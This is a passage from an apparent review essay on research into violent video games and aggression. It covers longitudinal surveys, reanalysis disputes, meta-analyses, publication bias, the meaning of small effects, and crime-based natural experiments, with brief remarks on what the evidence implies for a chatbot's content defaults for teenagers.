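The evidence for selection was inconsistent. Adolescents who were more physically aggressive than usual for them at the third survey had moved to more violent games by the fourth (0.12), but between the first and second surveys the relationship was negative (-0.10). The positive result came from those who were 13 or younger at the start. Lacko and colleagues suspect that the pandemic affected the early surveys. The results could also be due to chance, since the team tested 24 such paths across the two directions and found three significant, when about one would be expected by chance alone.

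Most earlier long-term studies surveyed people only twice, which is too few times to properly separate differences between people from changes within the same person. The pooled link of roughly 0.1 reported in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* may therefore partly reflect stable differences between people.

The few studies that separated changes within a person from differences between people disagree. Lacko and colleagues describe two three-wave studies by Teng and colleagues in which aggression or bullying rose when a person's violent gaming did, although participants rated the violence of their own games. They also describe work by Kersten and Greitemeyer, who questioned people over 27 sessions and found an effect of 0.01 in one study and none in another.

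### Six objections and the replies

Teng then reanalysed the public Czech data with Bushman. They raised six objections to the original study in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). The Czech team replied in June 2026 in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The study infers causes from correlations. | The team used causal language only to say that it had found no causal evidence. |
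| It misrepresents the General Aggression Model. | Four hypotheses appeared with their direction reversed, a typing error that did not affect the analysis. |
| Adolescents with more affective empathy were more aggressive, which is the opposite of what one would expect. | The expected link is weak (about -0.10), and further checks revealed no problem with the empathy measure. |
| The measures may not be valid. | A longer version of the aggression scales gave the same pattern, and no scoring of the games consistently supported the theory. |
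| Too many data are missing. | Other ways of handling the missing answers led to the same interpretation. |
| The model has too many variables. | Two smaller models gave nearly the same results. |

The missing data are a bigger concern than the table suggests. Only 1,052 of the 3,010 adolescents answered the fourth survey. If those who were becoming more aggressive were also more likely to drop out, the study would underestimate any harm. Lacko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally test for this kind of loss.

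Teng and Bushman's reanalysis did not find the predicted effect on aggression either. Violent gaming was strongly linked to higher aggression when they compared different people, but within the same person over time, more violent gaming went with less aggression. The only within-person result that supported the theory was that more violent gaming predicted lower cognitive empathy. According to Lacko and colleagues, this result was no longer significant when the model assumed the same effect across every interval, or when it accounted for aggression at the first survey.

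### How to score a player's games

Teng and Bushman also objected to scoring adolescents by their most violent game. Researchers can choose how to calculate this score, much as they can with the noise blasts in laboratory experiments. The three players below are based on examples in the Czech team's reply.

| Player | Ratings of the games named | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
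| B | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| C | 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 11 |

The maximum rating puts C's exposure highest and B's lowest. The mean puts A above C, even though C plays two games more violent than any of A's. The sum puts B above A, although none of B's games is rated above 2. The maximum also has a weakness, because it gives the same score to someone who plays three extremely violent games and someone who plays one of them and two puzzle games. Data on hours per game would help, but the Czech team had not asked for them.

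Lacko and colleagues reran the model with other scores and counted how many of about 105 results differed from those based on the maximum. They looked for results that gained or lost statistical significance and for effects whose size changed by more than 0.05.

| Score used | Significance changed | Size changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 (3.8%) | 3 (2.9%) | 0 |
| Sum | 5 (4.8%) | 4 (3.8%) | 0 |
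| Mean × playing time | 4 (3.8%) | 1 (1.0%) | 0 |
| Mean × playing time, using the reanalysis's figures | 9 (8.6%) | 7 (6.7%) | 3 (2.9%) |

According to Lacko and colleagues, the averages in the reanalysis (last row) do not match the raw data. One participant named games rated 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis lists their average as 4. Across all participants, its averages correlate at only 0.88 with the correct ones. Teng and Bushman did not supply the code that produced them.

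The low percentages are somewhat reassuring, but the table covers every result in the model, and only a few concern the effect of games on aggression. A change in one of those few would matter more than several changes elsewhere. Lacko and colleagues concede that their findings are not fully robust, and most of the differences fall between the third and fourth surveys. Some scores produced negative effects of violent games on aggression. None consistently produced the positive effects that the General Aggression Model predicts, so the choice of score does not explain the disagreement between the two teams.

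### Whether the harm came before the first survey

They disagree mainly about what the stable differences mean. Teng and Bushman argue that a survey of adolescents begins partway through their exposure to violent games. A 14-year-old may have played them for years, and any harm from those years would already be part of his usual level of aggression. The model would count that harm as a difference between persons. In the invented example, Adam's four fights might be the result of a childhood full of violent games, and no analysis of his ups and downs at 14 would reveal it.

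This is their strongest point, and it limits what any null result from the model can prove. But it does not show that the harm occurred, because the same stable difference would appear if Adam had been a difficult child who liked violent games from the start.

Lacko and colleagues reply that harm which builds up over years should show up in their data. Older adolescents have had longer to accumulate it, so the links with violent games should vary with age, but neither team found this pattern for effects on aggression or empathy. The group's average levels also stayed flat over the four surveys. And under the theory, each exposure changes a person's thoughts and feelings at the time, which should produce ups and downs within a person. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out harm that was complete by the age of 11.

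The most serious charge from the Czech team, Lacko and colleagues, is that the General Aggression Model is unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific, because positive, null and negative results can all be made to fit it. Teng and Bushman attribute the missing long-term effect to exposure before the study. They suggest that the negative within-person effect fits catharsis, the idea that acting out aggression releases it. But catharsis contradicts the model, and Bushman's own earlier research rejected it.

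The charge is fair against this defence of the theory but goes too far when applied to the theory itself. It would count against the General Aggression Model if heavy players of violent games were no more aggressive than anyone else, and in the Czech data they are more aggressive. But the model does not state how large the effect should be, how long it takes to build up or at what ages. Lacko and colleagues want its supporters to set out such predictions in a formal model that future surveys could contradict.

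### Play time from company records

Surveys of gaming usually rely on people's memory of what they played and for how long, and such reports are inaccurate. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) used game companies' records instead in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*. Electronic Arts and Square Enix supplied the start and end times of every session for 2,580 players of *Apex Legends*, which has a European rating of 16, or *Outriders*, an adults-only game with dismemberment and torture. In three surveys over six weeks, the players also rated how often they had felt angry on a scale from 1 to 7.

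The team used the same kind of model as Lacko and colleagues. Playing an hour a day more than usual predicted slightly lower anger over the next two weeks, by 0.01 points for *Apex Legends* players and 0.02 points for *Outriders* players. At that rate, lowering an *Outriders* player's anger by half a point would take 25 extra hours of play a day, which is impossible. Anger also had little effect on play. Someone who felt one point angrier than usual played one or two minutes more per day afterwards.

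The estimate for *Apex Legends* is less certain than it seems. If the true effect were at the top of its margin of error, playing 1.6 more hours a day would raise anger by half a point, which many parents would care about. At the top of the margin for *Outriders*, the same increase would take 5.6 more hours a day.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, even though the records are accurate. The companies emailed 990,000 players, and only 0.18% of those invited from *Apex Legends* and 2.78% from *Outriders* agreed to take part. Fewer than a quarter of the final sample remained by the third survey. People whom the games make furious may have been less willing to take part. The median participant was 33, and the single question about anger did not measure whether anyone tried to hurt somebody. The study's main value for research on teenagers is its method, which researchers could apply to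 them if companies shared the data.

### Two studies that found a link

*Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, the study of Chinese pupils that found effects in both directions, looks at first like strong evidence against these null results. It surveyed 259 pupils, about 13 years old at the start, three times in a year. Exposure to violent television, films and games at the first survey predicted aggression at the second with a standardised effect of 0.39, far larger than any effect in the Czech study. The effect from the second survey to the third was 0.15.

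All the pupils came from six classes in one school, and they reported both their own aggression and the violence of what they watched and played. The study used an ordinary cross-lagged model, which controls for a pupil's aggression at the previous survey but does not separate the pupil's stable level of aggression from changes over time. One questionnaire measures that stable level imperfectly, so if some pupils are consistently more aggressive and also prefer violent media, part of that difference can appear as an effect of the media.

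The paper does not refute the rival theory that violent media mainly affect young people with aggressive temperaments or violent homes, though it claims to. It compared boys with girls, richer families with poorer ones, and rural families with urban ones, but did not compare pupils by temperament or by violence at home.

Another study began early enough to answer part of Teng and Bushman's objection about starting midstream. Pagani, Gilker Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, used records of 1,945 children born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. When the children were three and a half and four and a half, a parent, nearly always the mother, reported how often they watched programmes or films with a lot of violence. At 15, the children answered questions about their own aggression and trouble with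 the law.

Boys who had watched more violence before starting school reported slightly more physical aggression (a standardised effect of 0.07), more use of threats or force to get what they wanted (0.07) and more contact with the police and courts (0.08). They did not report significantly more hitting back when someone hurt or threatened them. Among girls, none of the four outcomes was linked to watching violence. None of the three positive results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight tests, though that correction is harsh when the outcomes overlap as much as these do.

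The measures were also rough. A parent's answer to one question was the only measure of how much violence a child saw on television, and parents may have been reluctant to admit to much of it. The physical aggression scale included gossip and mockery as well as gang fights and weapons.

The study's great strength is its long list of controls, including the child's aggression at 18 months, hostile parenting, family income and the parents' history of antisocial behaviour. These controls were needed because children who watched more violence were also more likely to have seen physical aggression at home and to have parents with a history of antisocial behaviour. But the researchers recorded each of these only as present or absent, so a home with one violent incident counted the same as a home with violence every week. Differences of this kind, which the controls did not capture, could produce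 effects as small as 0.07.

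## Pooled results and what a very small effect means

No single experiment or survey has settled whether violent games make people more aggressive, so both sides rely on meta-analyses. In the best known, published in 2010, Craig Anderson and his colleagues pooled laboratory experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. They reported links of about r = 0.2 between violent games and aggression, little sign of publication bias, and larger effects in the better experiments. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann wrote that the work nailed the coffin shut on doubts that violent games increase aggression.

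Later meta-analyses have mostly found smaller effects. Much of the argument is now about whether an average so close to zero means anything.

### Publication bias in the laboratory experiments

In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, who also ran the *Doom II* experiment, reanalysed Anderson's data with two colleagues. They compared each experiment's result with its size. Small experiments are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, while the results of large experiments should lie close to it. On a graph, the results then form a symmetrical funnel. If small experiments with null results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel is missing, and small experiments seem to find larger effects than large ones.

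The experiments on aggressive behaviour showed this pattern. The funnel plot was most lopsided among the experiments that Anderson's team had rated as best, because nearly all of those experiments had statistically significant results. Hilgard's team concluded that these experiments may have found larger effects only because publication bias was stronger among them.

To correct for this bias, researchers have to guess the missing results. One method, trim and fill, adds imaginary studies until the funnel is symmetrical. It lowered the estimated effect on behaviour from 0.21 to 0.18. Another, the p-curve, uses only the significant results and examines how far they fall below the 5% threshold. If an effect is real, most should fall well below it, but the results of the best-rated experiments were spread fairly evenly below it. That suggests either that there was no effect or that researchers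 had adjusted their analyses until something became significant. The p-curve estimate was 0.08. Overall, Hilgard's team thought the effect was at most 0.15 and might be as small as 0.02.

An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, but about 960 to detect one of 0.08. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments had fewer than 140.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, accepted that selective publication had distorted the evidence. They tried several other corrections, many of which left the effect fairly close to the original estimate, and concluded that the field had overstated the effect only modestly. Hilgard doubted that these corrections went far enough. For example, one averaged the five most precise studies, but journals can publish precise studies selectively too. Nobody can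 see the unpublished results, so whether one accepts 0.02 or 0.15 depends largely on which correction one trusts.

*Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020) found a similar problem in the research behind the task force's report on violent games. Weak methods and researchers' expectations seemed to have inflated the effects, especially in experiments. The link with aggressive behaviour was negligible, and the links with aggressive thoughts and feelings were small. The link with desensitisation, or growing numb to violence, was stronger. This gives some support to Bushman's claim about numbness, although the later brain-scanning experiment by Lengersdorff and colleagues contradicted that claim.

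### Two meta-analyses of studies over time

Hilgard's team did not challenge the studies that followed young people over time, which are also more relevant to a content default than experiments in which people play for 15 minutes. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 of these longer studies, with more than 17,000 participants, in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (2018). The participants' average age ranged from 9 to 19 across the studies, and the surveys were between three months and four years apart. Hull told Scientific American that he had kept reading criticisms of the field and thinking "that's just not true", so to avoid some of the usual faults, his team chose studies that measured physical aggression, such as hitting, and took account of how aggressive the participants had been at the start.

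Violent gaming predicted later aggression with a standardised effect of 0.106, which fell to 0.078 when the analysis included every available control variable. Both figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. A participant one standard deviation above average in violent gaming would later be 0.078 standard deviations more aggressive than an otherwise similar participant with average exposure.

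Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson preregistered their own meta-analysis, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (2020). They argued that Prescott's team had missed several studies and recorded some effects as larger than the original papers had reported. Their 28 samples included about 21,000 young people, and the average effect was 0.059.

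The two results are closer than one would expect from the argument between the teams. Their margins of error overlap (0.053 to 0.102 and 0.034 to 0.084), and neither team found publication bias. Drummond and colleagues correctly point out that the share of variation explained fell by 43%, from 0.61% to 0.35%, but the drop looks large mainly because both numbers are so small.

Their findings about study quality matter more. They gave each sample a point for each of six good practices, including preregistration and questioning a parent as well as the child. Three of the six practices were associated with clearly smaller effects.

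| Practice | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression measure that researchers cannot alter | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Aggression measure validated in clinical settings | -0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of the games' violence | 0.028 | 0.079 |

In the ten samples with at least three of the practices, the average effect was 0.012, with a margin of error from -0.010 to 0.034. Drummond and colleagues suspect that loose measures let researchers choose the version that fits their expectations. In support of this, papers that cited no opposing research reported an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others.

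The figure of 0.012 comes from an exploratory analysis, which preregistration does not protect. Another possible explanation for the results on clinical measures is that these measures, which clinicians use to identify children with serious problems, miss a slight rise in ordinary aggression. Preregistration limited the team's choices, but they still had to judge which effect to take from each study, and Ferguson had long taken a side in the dispute.

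The quality of the measures may explain an odd result in the earlier meta-analysis. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants, a smaller one among Asian participants and no significant effect among Hispanic participants. Drummond and colleagues reply that most of the research on Latino participants took place in Laredo, Texas, and used a well-validated questionnaire. They think the questionnaire is a more likely explanation than any immunity to the effects of games.

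The teams also had to decide how many other influences to control for. Ferguson's earlier meta-analysis, *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children* (2015), covered only children and adolescents, because most studies had used college students. Its pooled effects, which were adjusted for other variables, were not significant. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) called the use of adjusted effects unjustified and noted that earlier meta-analyses had found larger, significant effects. Controlling for too many variables could explain that difference, but in the 2020 meta-analysis, samples with more of the relevant controls did not have significantly smaller effects.

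### A larger figure from 2026

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled 153 studies that followed children and adolescents over time. Video gaming correlated with aggression at 0.16, more than twice the average Drummond and colleagues found.

The two figures measure different things. Teague and colleagues pooled studies of video gaming in general, so a child who played football video games every night could count as heavily exposed. Only about a fifth of the effects in the whole review were adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, so selection could account for much of the link. A statistical test also showed signs of publication bias in the studies of gaming and aggression. This makes the result weak evidence about violent content. The team also looked for research on AI chatbots but found too little to pool for most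 outcomes.

### The case that the rival meta-analyses agree

In 2019 two Harvard researchers, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, argued that the meta-analyses disagreed much less than they appeared to. They reanalysed Anderson's from 2010, Ferguson's from 2015 and Prescott's from 2018. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they first reproduced each one's main result as closely as possible, then repeated the analysis using only studies that followed people over time or adjusted for their earlier aggression. Across the six analyses, most effects were slightly above zero.

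Part of the apparent conflict came from researchers' focus on statistical significance. Suppose one meta-analysis finds an average effect of 0.05, with a confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.11, and reports no significant effect. Another finds 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.11, and reports that violent games increase aggression. The conclusions contradict each other even though the estimates are nearly the same.

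An average effect of 0.06 could mean an effect of about 0.06 everywhere, or 0.30 in a fifth of settings and none in the rest. Mathur and VanderWeele therefore estimated what share of the true effects exceeded various thresholds.

For example, suppose the effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05, close to the spread Drummond and colleagues found within their larger groups of samples. About 88% of the effects would then be above zero and 21% above 0.10, but fewer than 1% would be above 0.20.

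For Anderson's meta-analysis, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated an average effect of 0.14 after correcting for publication bias. They also estimated that all of the true effects were above zero, 76% were above 0.10 and 10% were above 0.20. Some of the studies found negative effects, but that can happen by chance when the true effect is slightly positive.

Drummond and Sauer made a more serious objection in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, arguing that Mathur and VanderWeele had treated the meta-analyses as equally sound. If the same faults inflate the results in all of them, the meta-analyses will agree and still be wrong. Mathur and VanderWeele accepted that they had not resolved the disputes about method, but they did show that the camps disagree less about the numbers than about how much to trust them.

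### Whether violent media affect younger children more

Even knowing the full spread of effects across studies would not show which children are most at risk, because each study's effect is an average over its participants. A few strongly affected children could be hidden among hundreds of others. For defaults that vary by age, the more specific question is whether younger children are more susceptible than older ones.

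In *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006), a meta-analysis covering several kinds of media, Bushman and Huesmann found larger short-term effects in adults and larger long-term effects in children. In their view, a violent scene affects adults at once because it brings to mind aggressive scripts they have already rehearsed well. Children have fewer scripts but learn new ones more easily, so more of what they see stays with them.

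The newer meta-analyses do not confirm this for games. Drummond and colleagues found that the average age of a sample made no significant difference to the effect. Teague and colleagues found few age differences for any outcome. The one they highlight is that social media and depression were more closely linked at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11.

These are weak tests. No sample in Prescott's meta-analysis had an average age below 9, so the meta-analysis offers almost no evidence about 6-year-olds. A comparison of 28 samples by average age could also easily miss a real difference, especially if studies of younger children used different questionnaires.

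Research has not clearly established that violent games affect aggression differently in 9-year-olds and 14-year-olds. A developer that sets a stricter default for 9-year-olds therefore needs another reason, such as the greater chance that a bloody scene will frighten a younger child.

### What an effect of 0.06 would do

If the average found by Drummond and colleagues, rounded to 0.06, were entirely causal, differences in violent gaming would explain about 0.4% of the variation in aggression between young people (0.06 squared is 0.0036). Knowing only what a teenager played would barely help anyone predict how aggressive that teenager was.

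The same effect looks larger across a whole population. If "highly aggressive" means scoring more than two standard deviations above the present average, about 22,800 in every million teenagers are highly aggressive, assuming scores are normally distributed. If everyone's exposure to violent games rose by one standard deviation, everyone's aggression would rise by 0.06 standard deviations, and about 26,200 in every million would exceed the same cutoff, an increase of 15%.

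Both figures are correct, but sceptics tend to quote the 0.4%, as Drummond and colleagues do when they compare the variation explained. Mathur and VanderWeele's argument is closer to the 15% figure, because a small effect of something millions of people do can produce many extra cases.

The calculation assumes that the whole link is causal, but the surveys that compare people with themselves give good reason to doubt this. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed. On many questionnaires most children score near the bottom and a few score very high, so the share above a cutoff could change by a different amount. The calculation further assumes that each increase in exposure adds the same amount of aggression for every player, however much he already plays. A "highly aggressive" teenager in this example has a high score on a questionnaire, which is very different from having committed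 a violent crime.

A rise of one standard deviation for everyone would be an enormous change in what teenagers play. A chatbot's default would probably change their total exposure to violent media much less. If the default changed exposure by a tenth of a standard deviation, and if chatbot text affected teenagers as violent games do, which nobody has shown, the number of highly aggressive teenagers would change by about 320 in a million.

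### The smallest effect that matters

Drummond and colleagues preregistered 0.10 as the smallest meaningful effect. One of the paper's reviewers argued for about 0.04 and another for about 0.20. The table below repeats the calculation for these three values and for the averages of 0.012 and 0.06.

| Effect (r) | Variation explained | Share above the cutoff after the rise | Extra highly aggressive teenagers per million |
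|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.01% | 2.3% | 700 |
| 0.04 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 2,200 |
| 0.06 | 0.36% | 2.6% | 3,400 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 2.9% | 6,000 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 3.6% | 13,200 |

The number of extra cases rises smoothly, with no point at which the harm begins to matter. Statistics cannot determine how many extra cases are acceptable, because that depends on how serious they are and on the drawbacks of preventing them.

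Drummond and colleagues are more worried that effects below 0.10 may not be real. If a teenager answers questions about both his games and his fights, a bad mood or a wish to shock can raise both answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of almost everything about people to correlate weakly with everything else. In a large sample, these weak correlations become statistically significant. Drummond and colleagues say that, by the same logic, one could call for restrictions on potatoes or eyeglasses to protect young people's mental health.

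Ferguson and a colleague tested this idea in 2019 by adding deliberately irrelevant variables to an analysis of aggression. Violent gaming predicted aggression no better than the irrelevant variables did, and the strongest predictor was the age at which a person had moved to a new city. Critics of video game research also point out that meta-analyses of psychic powers have reported effects of about the same size. That comparison is less damaging to the research, because it was far more plausible to begin with that violent games raise aggression than that people have psychic powers.

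The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer argue that even an effect of 0.05 can be worth taking seriously if researchers have estimated it reliably. Drummond and colleagues reply that studies of violent games do not meet this condition, and their comparison of stronger and weaker studies supports them. But a cutoff of 0.10 does not solve the problem, because poor methods can produce an effect of 0.12 and a real effect can be as small as 0.05. How a study measured aggression is more informative than whether its result is above the cutoff.

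### Whether small effects add up

Funder and Ozer's argument relies partly on the idea that an effect too small to notice on one day might become large if repeated over years. Teague and colleagues also argue that small effects can accumulate, and the General Aggression Model predicts that they will.

Whether small effects build up over time depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose a year of violent gaming raises a teenager's aggression by 0.06 standard deviations. If none of that increase faded, ten years of gaming would raise aggression by 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large change. If half of the accumulated effect faded each year, the total would be 0.06 after one year and 0.09 after two, and it would never exceed 0.12. An effect that disappeared within a day would not build up at all.

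If the effects accumulated, longer studies should find larger ones. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, but the trend was so weak that they interpreted it as showing little difference. Prescott and colleagues had found some sign that effects were larger in longer studies. According to Drummond and colleagues, that pattern appeared only in a model that assumes the same true effect in every study, and the results varied too much for that assumption.

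This counts against accumulation, but the length of a study is a poor measure of how long its participants have been playing. Teng and Bushman's objection to the Czech study, that the harm may have come before the first survey, applies here too. In longer studies, the games a child names at 10 may also be very different from the ones he plays at 13, which would shrink the measured effect even if the harm were growing.

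Small effects could also add up across many people, even if they don't last long in any one person. If a game sold tens of millions of copies and made each player very slightly more likely to start a fight, it might cause thousands of extra fights, though few parents would notice a change in their own child. Sceptics reply that anyone who makes this claim should be willing to test it against figures for the whole population, including those for violent crime.

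## Crime figures and natural experiments

Recorded violence has fallen while gaming has spread. The rate of violent crime in the United States dropped by 49% between 1993 and 2022, according to Scientific American, and by 2023 about 85% of American teenagers said they played video games. The Entertainment Software Association (2024), which represents the games industry, has published a chart showing that violent crime fell as game sales rose from 1998 to 2015.

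### Why the national trend is weak evidence

Bushman's reply that crime would have fallen further without violent games is hard to refute with these figures. If violent games raised the 2022 violent crime rate by 15%, the rate would have fallen by 56% without them, instead of 49% (0.51 / 1.15 = 0.44). If games lowered the rate by 15%, it would have fallen by 40% without them. Criminologists cannot predict the crime rate well enough to say which of these three falls they should have expected.

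The trend is evidence against a very large effect. If games had doubled violent crime, other causes would have had to cut it by about 75% to produce the observed fall. But other causes clearly matter a great deal, since the murder rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 people both in 1955, when nobody played video games, and in 2025.

Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Juvenile crime fell over about ten years in almost all western countries, as Berghuis, de Waard and colleagues report in *Dalende jeugdcriminaliteit* ("Falling juvenile crime"). This suggests a common cause, which could be games, but smartphones and social media spread through the same countries in the same years.

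### Violent films and assaults on the same night

A natural experiment offers a better comparison. It uses an outside event, such as a release date, that changes what people watch or play for reasons unrelated to their character. Film studios do not choose opening weekends according to how violent people feel, so researchers can compare crime on weekends with and without a violent blockbuster, much as an experimenter compares two groups.

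In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, the economists Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) compared American cinema audiences for violent films from 1995 to 2004 with nearly 2.3 million assaults, a category that included threats, reported to 1,781 police agencies. They took ratings of each film's violence, from 0 to 10, from a website for parents. *Spider-Man* counted as mildly violent and *Hannibal* as strongly violent. Strongly violent films drew 12 million people on some weekends and almost nobody on others.

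After the economists adjusted for the time of year, holidays, weather and major television events, larger audiences for violent films were associated with fewer assaults. Without those adjustments, assaults rose with the audiences for both violent and harmless films, because cinema visits and assaults are both more common in summer and on holidays.

A sudden storm could still increase cinema audiences and keep people off the streets, so the economists predicted each film's audience from its audience the following weekend, which the storm would not affect. The table gives the estimated change in assaults per million people who saw each type of film that day, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

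| Type of film | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | -1.3% (-2.3 to -0.3) | -1.9% (-3.1 to -0.7) |
| Mildly violent | -1.1% (-1.9 to -0.3) | -2.1% (-3.1 to -1.0) |
| Non-violent | -0.6% (-1.5 to 0.2) | -0.6% (-1.7 to 0.5) |

In total, Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no sign that the violence was postponed, since assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday, or one, two or three weeks later.

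The fall in assaults after violent films is better established than the difference between violent and non-violent films, since the margins of error in the table overlap. The national average may also hide local differences. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* repeated the analysis for separate local markets and found that violent films were associated with fewer assaults in some, more in others and no significant change in the rest. An analysis of many markets will produce some increases by chance, but people in different places may also give up different activities to see a film.

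### What people would otherwise have been doing

Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the evening result to time displacement, since people have almost no opportunity to assault anyone while they are watching a film in a cinema. They argue that violent films have a larger effect because these films attract more of the people who might otherwise get into fights.

This selection would have to be strong to explain the size of the effect. If violent people went to the cinema as often as everyone else, an audience of one million would include about one in 300 of them. The film would occupy them for roughly half the evening, so assaults would fall by only 0.17%. For assaults to fall by the observed 1.3%, violent people would have to be more than seven times overrepresented at strongly violent films. Spending records suggest that single men aged 18 to 29 were about three times overrepresented. The economists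 think the more violent men in that group could account for the rest, which is plausible but untested.

The fall in assaults after midnight needs another explanation, because by then most of the audience has left. Dahl and DellaVigna suggest that people who spend the evening at the cinema drink less. The effect was about one and a half times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could legally drink, as among those aged 17 to 20. Household records also showed lower spending on alcohol, but that result was not statistically significant.

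These findings are compatible with the laboratory experiments, which compare violent material with gentler material. The cinema study compares an evening at a violent film with whatever the audience would have done instead, which might have been several hours drinking in a bar. A violent film could make people more aggressive than a comedy would and still lead to less violence than an evening of drinking.

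Dahl and DellaVigna found some evidence that strongly violent films increase aggression. These films draw more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have reduced night-time assaults by about 3.1% per million viewers. The actual fall was 1.9%, and the difference may be aggression that the films caused. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold), and it assumes that violent people choose films in the same pattern as young men in general. That assumption could fail if, as the economists suggest, men take their girlfriends to mildly violent films and their drinking friends to strongly violent ones.

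Time displacement matters less for a chatbot's content default, which mainly changes what a teenager reads and may barely change his time on screen. If a chatbot declines to write a battle scene for a 14-year-old, he will probably ask for a different scene or open a game rather than go out drinking. A developer therefore cannot assume that a permissive default would prevent assaults, as a blockbuster seems to, or that a strict one would cause them.

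### Game sales, release dates and crime

Research on games has produced less consistent results. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward's *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016) compared sales of the 30 best-selling games with American crime reports from 2005 to 2011. It found no evidence that game sales increased crime and suggested that they might have reduced it slightly.

In an earlier draft, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), Engelstätter, Cunningham and Ward concluded that violent games made players more inclined to violence but kept them so busy that violent crime fell overall. The published abstract leaves out the two opposing effects and says only that crime perhaps fell, so the stronger claim deserves caution.

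Several other studies link games to less crime. Jiranaphawiboon, in *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?*, found fewer assaults by young men in weeks when very violent games sold well. Ward used the number of game shops in a county as a proxy for gaming and found that crime fell where that number grew. Death rates fell there too, so shops may have been opening in places that were already improving.

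Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020), in *Violent Video Games and Crime*, reached the opposite conclusion for almost the same years. They studied blockbuster games rated M (Mature), which the American ratings board does not recommend for anyone under 17. In the weeks after these games came out, crime rose by about 8% among young people and 2% among adults. It did not change after the release of games rated suitable for everyone. There was also no increase after M-rated releases in counties that ban alcohol sales, which the researchers take as a sign that games lead to crime only when combined with alcohol.

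This is the most direct evidence in the crime research against the sceptics, and it concerns the age group that matters most for defaults, but there are reasons to doubt it. Suziedelyte (2021) reports in *Is it only a game?* that more than half of the most popular M-rated games come out in autumn, so researchers can easily confuse the effects of a release with those of the season. Suziedelyte also found no significant increase in how long American boys played during the first three months after a release. Boys might have switched to more violent games without playing longer, but an 8% rise in youth crime would be a surprisingly large result of that switch.

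Beerthuizen, Weijters and van der Laan (2017), in *The release of Grand Theft Auto V and registered juvenile crime*, found that recorded youth crime in the Netherlands fell in the weeks after the game came out. Because the study covers only one release, something else that happened in those weeks could have caused the drop.

*Grand Theft Auto VI* will allow researchers to repeat the test. When its publisher delayed the game, Freethink's *Grand Theft Auto 6's delay could lead to a spike* speculated about whether crime would be higher as a result. Researchers could also use the delay as a check, because if crime fell as much around the abandoned release date as around the real one, the game could not be the reason.

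### Boys surveyed before and after a release

Police records include only reported violence. Suziedelyte instead used a national survey in which boys aged 8 to 18 and their parents described the boys' behaviour over the previous six months. The sample contained 2,556 boys, some of whom took part more than once between 2002 and 2015. Interview dates varied, so some boys were interviewed soon after the release of a popular M-rated game and others were not.

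Suziedelyte first used time diaries to measure how game releases affected play. Four and five months after a release, boys played 15 to 20 minutes more on weekdays, an increase of about a third. The delay may reflect falling prices or parents who took time to give in. Suziedelyte then tested whether the extra play predicted violence.

An extra hour of play a day lowered the chance that a boy aged 12 or over reported having seriously hurt someone by an estimated 17.8 percentage points. The estimate was not statistically significant, and its 90% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 37 points to a rise of about 1. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase in injuries, but it does little to establish whether there was a decrease.

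The parents' answers were less reassuring. The same extra hour made parents 15.6 percentage points more likely to describe a boy as breaking things on purpose, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Among boys aged 12 to 18, the increase was 20.2 points and statistically significant. Suziedelyte suggests that parents may notice outbursts just after a game, which boys do not report. The results could also be due to chance, because the paper tests several kinds of behaviour in many subgroups.

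Suziedelyte concludes that restricting sales to minors is unlikely to reduce violence. This conclusion is reasonable for serious injuries, but the results on destructive behaviour are too imprecise to support it. The diaries also did not record whether games were violent, so some of the extra play may have been harmless.

### A fighting show and slow changes

Most of these studies cannot detect harm that builds up slowly. If years of violent films had made a man more aggressive, he would be more aggressive on quiet weekends as well as on blockbuster ones, so comparing the two would not reveal the change.

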